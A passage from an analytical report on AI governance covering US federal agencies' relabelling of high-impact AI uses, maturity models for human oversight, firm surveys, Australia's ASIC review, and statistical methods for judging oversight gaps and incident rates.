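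FedScoop found one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos laboratory. The chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. But the inventory listed the tool as not high-impact, and the minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses, so the laboratory didn't need a waiver if that classification was right.

### Closing a gap by changing the label

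An agency with an incomplete high-impact entry can do the missing work, stop using the AI, obtain a waiver or decide that the use was never high-impact. Relabelling the use takes far less effort than testing a system and setting up an appeals process, and the use then no longer counts as a shortfall, even if nothing else about it has changed.

Some reclassifications are justified. The Department of Energy's two reclassified uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, were Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants. Few people would call an assistant that drafts meeting notes a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. Requiring the full set of minimum practices for that use would have been excessive, so the new label may have corrected a mistake.

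But both entries describe products, which makes either label hard to defend. One employee might use Copilot Studio to build an assistant that finds safety manuals, which is probably not high-impact, while another builds one that scores job applicants, which probably is. The laboratory would need a separate entry for each, for the reasons given earlier about choosing the use case as the unit.

The FBI's threat triage is harder to classify, because whether the AI is a principal basis for a decision depends on how many reports go unread. If an agent reads every report, an agency can fairly argue that the software only sorts them and doesn't decide whether to investigate anyone. But if an office receives 1,000 reports a day and its agents can read only the 200 that the software ranks highest, the ranking is the main reason that nobody acts on the other 800 that day. The classification should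 take the number of unread reports into account.

An agency could test a disputed case by hiding the AI's output from staff in a random sample of decisions. Suppose benefit officers stop 80% of the payments that the software flags when they can see the flag. If they stop 75% when they can't see it, they are reaching nearly the same decisions from the rest of the file. If they stop only 30%, the flag accounts for more than half of the stopped payments, and the agency would find it hard to call the flag a minor factor.

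A similar dispute has since arisen over hiring. M-25-21 requires agencies to presume that AI used for pre-employment screening and hiring is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI likely falls outside this category if it supports the evaluation of applicants or checks quality before a job offer, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports.

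This could be right for a tool that summarises an application for a manager who then reads it, but it would be wrong if managers skip applications that the tool scores low, a pattern Britain's data protection regulator found among employers. General advice about a kind of software can't show which way a particular office is using it.

Other organisations can make unjustified relabelling harder with little effort. Whoever lowers a use's classification should record the old label, the new label and which fact about the use changed or turned out to be wrong. Someone outside the unit that runs the AI should approve the decision. Noting whether a compliance deadline was near also helps. The Energy and EPA changes appeared in the month of the deadline. That is a reason to examine them, but it doesn't show bad faith, because officials also read their old entries more carefully when a deadline is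 near.

### Excessive oversight stays hidden

M-25-21 tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements, but the inventory isn't much help in finding them because its risk questions cover only deployed high-impact uses. Agencies don't have to answer questions about safeguards for the 3,166 entries they didn't class as high-impact, about 88% of the total.

Even where the questions apply, the answers can show that there is too little oversight but not that there is too much. An agency can report that it has an independent review and an appeals process, but it can't report that three people approve each output when one would be enough.

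There is some indirect evidence of excessive caution. Current and former federal technologists told Brookings that a risk-averse culture slows the adoption of AI. But they were talking mainly about reluctance to try new systems rather than needless checking of systems already running, so their interviews are not evidence that agencies can safely cut their reviews.

OMB could learn more without adding fields to every entry. It could take a random sample of 200 deployed uses that agencies don't class as high-impact, and ask the agencies how many outputs staff review, how long each review takes and how often reviews change the result. The same sample would show whether some of those uses should have been classed as high-impact.

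## What the gaps say about governance maturity

At the April 2026 deadline, only some federal agencies could show that they had followed their own rules on AI. Governance maturity is how reliably an organisation can do this, and maturity models usually grade it in levels. A completed gap analysis provides much of the evidence for a grade, but that evidence is easy to misread.

An organisation can follow its rules reliably even when the rules are bad. The hypothetical insurer follows its wasteful rule on letter labels but not its sound rule on denials. Comparing nominal with actual oversight therefore measures maturity, while comparing actual with appropriate oversight shows whether customers get the protection they need.

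### How maturity models grade organisations

Most maturity models follow a template from software engineering, the Capability Maturity Model. It dates from the late 1980s and places an organisation on one of five levels, from improvised work at the bottom to continuous improvement at the top.

Manheim and Homewood adapted a later model of this kind, from Microsoft, to grade how teams supervise AI. A team at level 1 has not defined its risks or checked whether its controls address them. At level 2, it has a patchy list of risks and often wrongly claims that oversight addresses them. At level 3, it correctly matches risks to oversight methods but doesn't monitor all the important ones. At level 4, it also analyses trade-offs and chooses suitable measures, but only for some stages of development or without continuous monitoring. At level 5, it covers every appropriate risk it has found, along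 with those disclosed for similar systems, and watches for new uses.

None of these levels requires a person to approve outputs. Manheim and Homewood accept that some uses may need no oversight, such as a text adventure game built on models with their own safeguards. The insurer could stop checking most letter labels and still get a high grade, as long as it had worked out what a wrong label costs.

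The model favours organisations that publish. Level 3 and above require public documentation, so on a strict reading, an insurer that tested its handlers every month but published nothing would stay at level 2 or below.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) reject the single maturity scale in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, although two of them had published a five-level one in 2025. In March and April 2026, teams based in Sweden, Italy and the United States interviewed 18 senior practitioners from fields such as telecoms, defence, banking and government about generative AI in software engineering. Their organisations were too different to rank on one scale, so the researchers designed a "health check" with eight dimensions, including how much authority the AI has, how the organisation tests it and how people oversee it. Each dimension has five levels. The researchers don't combine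 them into a total or treat a higher level as better.

### Fewer approvals don't mean a higher grade

The health check's scale for human oversight runs as follows:

| Level | What people do |
|---|---|
| 1. None | Accept outputs without systematic review |
| 2. Reactive | Step in after somebody detects a problem |
| 3. Human-in-the-loop | Review outputs at set points before anything happens |
| 4. Human-on-the-loop | Monitor the AI and intervene only in exceptional cases |
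| 5. Strategic | Set the aims, limits and rules for exceptions, then leave the AI to work with little supervision |

Level 3 was the most common level among the interviewees' organisations. Many interviewees expected their organisations to move to level 4, but few organisations had done so, and no interviewee described level 5 as already in operation.

This finding rests on what senior staff told the researchers, and staff at the hypothetical insurer could honestly have placed its denials at level 3. The sample also leans towards large organisations and people willing to discuss their practices. The study is about software engineering, so it doesn't conflict with the Fabric study, where outputs could take effect without approval in eight of 20 uses. Greenberg's *Human-in-the-loop Still in 69% of AI Decisions as Adoption Soars* reports on a survey of 842 technology leaders by the software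 company Dynatrace. The headline figure implies that nearly a third of AI-powered decisions have no human check, but it comes from a vendor's survey, not from logs.

The order of the levels can mislead because human review increases from level 1 to level 3 and then decreases. At both level 1 and level 5, most outputs take effect without anyone reading them, but at level 5 somebody has set limits that work. An organisation that has written limits but doesn't enforce them could claim to be at level 5 when it is at level 1.

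If the insurer treated every move up the scale as an improvement, it would count two very different changes as progress. Replacing approval of letter labels with monitoring would move that use up a level and save hours of work. Replacing approval of denials with monitoring would also move that use up a level, but wrong denials could rise from about 36 a day to 60 because the handlers would no longer catch the 24 they catch now.

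Some uses cannot legally go above level 3. A defence architect told Bosch and colleagues that national law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions, which prevents human-on-the-loop operation whatever the technology can do. His organisation would rank lower on a maturity ladder because it obeys the law.

Another interviewee, who works on autonomous underwater vehicles, described engineers who gave a vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. After its third obstacle, the $5 million vehicle went off course and triggered its kill switch. Repeating the tests first would have been the more mature choice. He wants people in the loop at first, with control released gradually as confidence grows.

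Bosch and colleagues propose comparing the AI's authority with the organisation's capacity to support it through testing, data controls, technical containment and human oversight. Giving AI more authority than the organisation can support creates risk, while providing more support than that authority requires creates friction. This is close to the distinction between underprotected and overprotected uses, applied to a whole organisation. At one government ministry, about 94% of staff used generative AI daily while the policies were still being written, which the researchers count as risk. At one bank, every AI system needed a human in the loop even though the AI only assisted staff. The researchers count this as partly friction, while the interviewee described it as a deliberate trade-off to lower risk.

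The proposal doesn't fit its own oversight scale very well. It treats human oversight as support for the AI's authority, so a higher level ought to mean more support, but levels 4 and 5 involve less review than level 3. Taken literally, the proposal implies that an organisation whose AI had too much authority could correct the imbalance by requiring approval for fewer outputs.

It would be better to grade what oversight achieves. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation when no better measure is available. One way to apply this is to take coverage as the share of the AI's errors that fall among the reviewed outputs:

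share of errors corrected = coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose one firm reviews every output. Its reviewers catch 40% of errors and 90% of their corrections take effect, so it corrects 36% of errors. A second firm reviews only the riskiest half of its outputs, which contain 80% of the errors. Its reviewers catch 70% of those and all their corrections take effect, so it corrects 56% of all errors. The second firm is better protected even though people review a smaller share of its outputs. But if it had chosen that half at random, the reviewed outputs would contain only about 50% of the errors, and it would correct about 35%.

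### Surveys of firms

In August 2026, PwC UK, which sells advice on AI governance, published a survey by the trade publication CIO.com in *Human oversight*. In the survey, 93% of decision-makers called AI oversight important or critical, but only 7% had it consistently embedded across the organisation. Among IT leaders, 92% were highly confident that they could override AI outputs, while 23% were completely confident that their workforce understood AI's limitations.

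PwC's article doesn't give the sample size. With 100 respondents, the 95% interval for the 7% figure would run from about 3% to 14%, and with 1,000, from about 6% to 9%. If the respondents are typical, few organisations claim consistent oversight in either case.

The survey's wording is a bigger problem, because it compares people who are highly confident about overrides with people who are completely confident about their staff. A manager who is highly but not completely confident about both would count in the 92% and not in the 23%. The difference in confidence could therefore be much smaller than 69 points. Bosch and colleagues' study gives some support to the worry about staff, since most of the organisations in it were at the bottom two levels for sustaining skills.

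Other surveys produce very different figures:

- Mitchell (2026), in *UK tech leaders back AI, but skills & governance lag*, reports that 78% of 200 senior IT leaders at large UK organisations cited human oversight in a survey by the consultancy Wavestone.
- BSI (2026), the British standards body, which has a commercial interest in AI governance, tabulates a study in which 12% of organisations had human oversight policies for AI systems.
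- In a US survey of 310 business leaders by PwC (2025), 61% placed their organisation at one of two stages where responsible AI is actively part of core operations.

These figures can all be true at once. An organisation may have a reviewer somewhere but no policy, or a policy that only some departments follow. One careless department is enough to keep an organisation out of PwC's 7%. None of these figures measures how well the reviewers work.

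PwC also writes that organisations frequently apply human oversight to routine, low-risk decisions, while decisions that need judgement get limited or inconsistent scrutiny. If so, both kinds of gap would be common, and most firms would have good reason to look for them. But PwC's published figures don't measure this. In the closest ones, 45% to 48% of organisations said they concentrate human judgement on validating outputs, investigating anomalies, and monitoring risk or compliance, but staff can do any of these for a trivial use or a dangerous one.

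Testing the claim would require data on how many hours go into reviewing each use and how much harm an error could do. The insurer spends 12 hours a day reviewing denials and 8 hours 40 minutes approving letter labels and meeting summaries, so about 42% of that time goes to mostly low-risk outputs. A survey of review hours at many firms could show whether the insurer is typical.

### What the Australian regulator found

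Regulators can demand documents as well as answers. *Beware the gap* (2024), a report by Australia's financial services regulator, ASIC, covers 23 firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. The firms reported 624 AI uses that affected consumers and were in operation or development in December 2023. ASIC also examined the firms' policies and met 12 of the firms in June 2024. The review is now dated, since generative AI made up only 5% of the uses in operation.

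ASIC compared each firm's governance maturity with the extent of its AI use:

| | Less mature governance | More mature governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant AI use** | 2 firms: governance lagged use | 8 firms: broadly aligned |
| **Low AI use** | 9 firms: broadly aligned | 4 firms: governance led use |

The two firms whose governance lagged were relatively small, and neither used generative AI. The nine firms in the bottom left were aligned only because they used little AI. Of the 23 firms, 14 planned to use more AI. Thirteen of those were improving their governance at the same time or planned to, and only one appeared to have improved it first.

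Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a human in the loop, but they used the term for several levels of oversight. For some models, a person made the decision with the model's help. For others, a person dealt with exceptions, helped to train the model or tested it periodically.

ASIC's grades depended largely on formal arrangements. The most mature firms generally had an AI strategy, a committee, reports to the board and policies covering the whole life of a system. ASIC did not test the outcomes of individual uses, so a firm with all these arrangements could still have given its reviewers too little time.

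### Signs of maturity in a gap analysis

One firm in ASIC's review kept a central register of its models and discovered, while answering ASIC's questions, that some models were missing from it. Other firms needed extra time to list their AI uses, and ASIC suspected that some had no inventory. A firm without a register has no missing entries to report, so the firm that kept one may look worse than firms that didn't.

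The same problem affects the share of uses marked "unknown". Suppose two insurers each have 120 AI uses. The first searches its contracts, network logs and access records, lists all 120 and can't say what the AI does in 30 of them. The second sends out a single questionnaire and lists 40 uses, two of them unknown. The first reports 25% unknown and the second 5%. But the second also missed 80 uses, so it has no useful information about 82 of its 120 (68%).

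A second, independent search can expose the difference. If the inventory lists *a* uses, the new search finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is:

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

If the careless insurer's inventory has 40 uses and an auditor's search finds 30, of which only 10 are in the inventory, the estimated total is 120 uses (40 × 30 ÷ 10). Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. The estimate is too low because uses that are easy to find tend to turn up in both the inventory and the search. Even so, the estimate is a fairer test of a first inventory than the share of unknowns, which becomes more informative if it stays high in the second year.

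A missing owner can mean that nobody is responsible for a use, or only that the previous owner left recently. A name in the owner field can also be misleading. According to People Matters' *67% CIOs and CTOs held accountable for AI systems*, an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives found that 67% of chief information and technology officers are held accountable for AI systems they don't fully control. In PwC's UK survey, the technology function was accountable for AI-supported decisions in 63% of organisations. That may be reasonable where IT also runs the process, but not for a use like the insurer's denials.

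The difference between nominal and actual oversight is the most direct sign of maturity. If tests in several departments show that staff can't do the reviews the manual requires, the organisation is probably writing rules without giving staff the time to follow them. But the workload may have jumped last month, or managers may have replaced approval with sampling for good reasons and not yet updated the manual. Who found the difference also matters, because a firm that found it by planting errors is checking its own rules, while one that learned of it from a customer's complaint may not be.

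If every gap is a shortfall, the firm may be under pressure to cut costs, and if every gap is an excess, managers may fear blame. But a few gaps can all be of the same kind by chance. If each gap were equally likely to be a shortfall or an excess, three gaps would all be of the same kind 25% of the time, and eight would be less than 1% of the time. The pattern can also reflect a deliberate choice, as when a hospital reviews everything during a pilot, or the assessor may have looked only for shortfalls. The insurer has three shortfalls and two excesses, which suggests that nobody has matched its oversight to the harm each use can do.

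Slow repairs are a worrying sign when the firm leaves customers exposed in the meantime. In one of ASIC's case studies, a lender's internal report described its credit-risk model as a "black box" with poor governance and no monitoring process. The report came about ten months after the model went into use, and the lender kept using it for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. A replacement takes time to build and test, so a long repair isn't damning if the firm limits the harm until the replacement is ready.

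The average time to close a gap can leave out the slowest repairs. Suppose a firm closes eight of its ten gaps in ten days each, and the other two are still open after 300 days. Its average is ten days, because the calculation counts only closed gaps. The firm should also report the age of its open gaps and whether a temporary limit is in place.

A high share of gaps closed by relabelling is another warning sign, although the first labels may have been wrong. If the mistakes went both ways, corrections should raise some labels and lower others. Among the federal uses that Brookings matched across two years, far more lost the high-impact label than gained it. Officials who labelled cautiously in the first year would mostly have labels to lower in the second, so the imbalance doesn't prove bad faith.

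### Whether mature organisations have fewer incidents

This evidence doesn't show that a higher maturity grade means fewer incidents. Bosch and colleagues leave it to future research whether organisations that balance authority and support have fewer incidents. ASIC didn't test outcomes in its review, and PwC's US survey relies on leaders' ratings of their own organisations. PwC's UK article cites a separate study in which the most "AI-fit" organisations captured up to seven times the value of others or more, but value is not a measure of safety, and governance was only one of nine factors.

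Reported incident counts could be a misleading measure of governance maturity, because mature organisations may notice more of their failures. A firm that has 20 failures and detects 90% of them records 18, while a firm that has 60 and detects 20% records only 12, despite having three times as many failures.

Firms with more mature governance may also use more AI. In ASIC's review, eight of the 12 such firms had significant AI use, compared with two of the 11 others. More use creates more chances to fail, so a fair study would compare firms by incidents per thousand decisions of similar seriousness.

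The study would also need a lot of firms. Suppose less mature firms average *a* incidents a year and more mature ones average *b*. If incidents occur at random and independently, the number of firms needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is roughly:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*a* + *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

If the averages are two and one, the study would need about 24 firms in each group, more than ASIC reviewed in total. If they are 0.2 and 0.1, it would need about 235 in each group. Both sample sizes would be larger if some firms were much more prone to failure than others at the same grade.

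Researchers could test sooner whether a higher maturity grade goes with better review by planting comparable errors at firms with different grades and checking whether reviewers at the higher-graded firms stop more of them. This wouldn't show how often real incidents happen.
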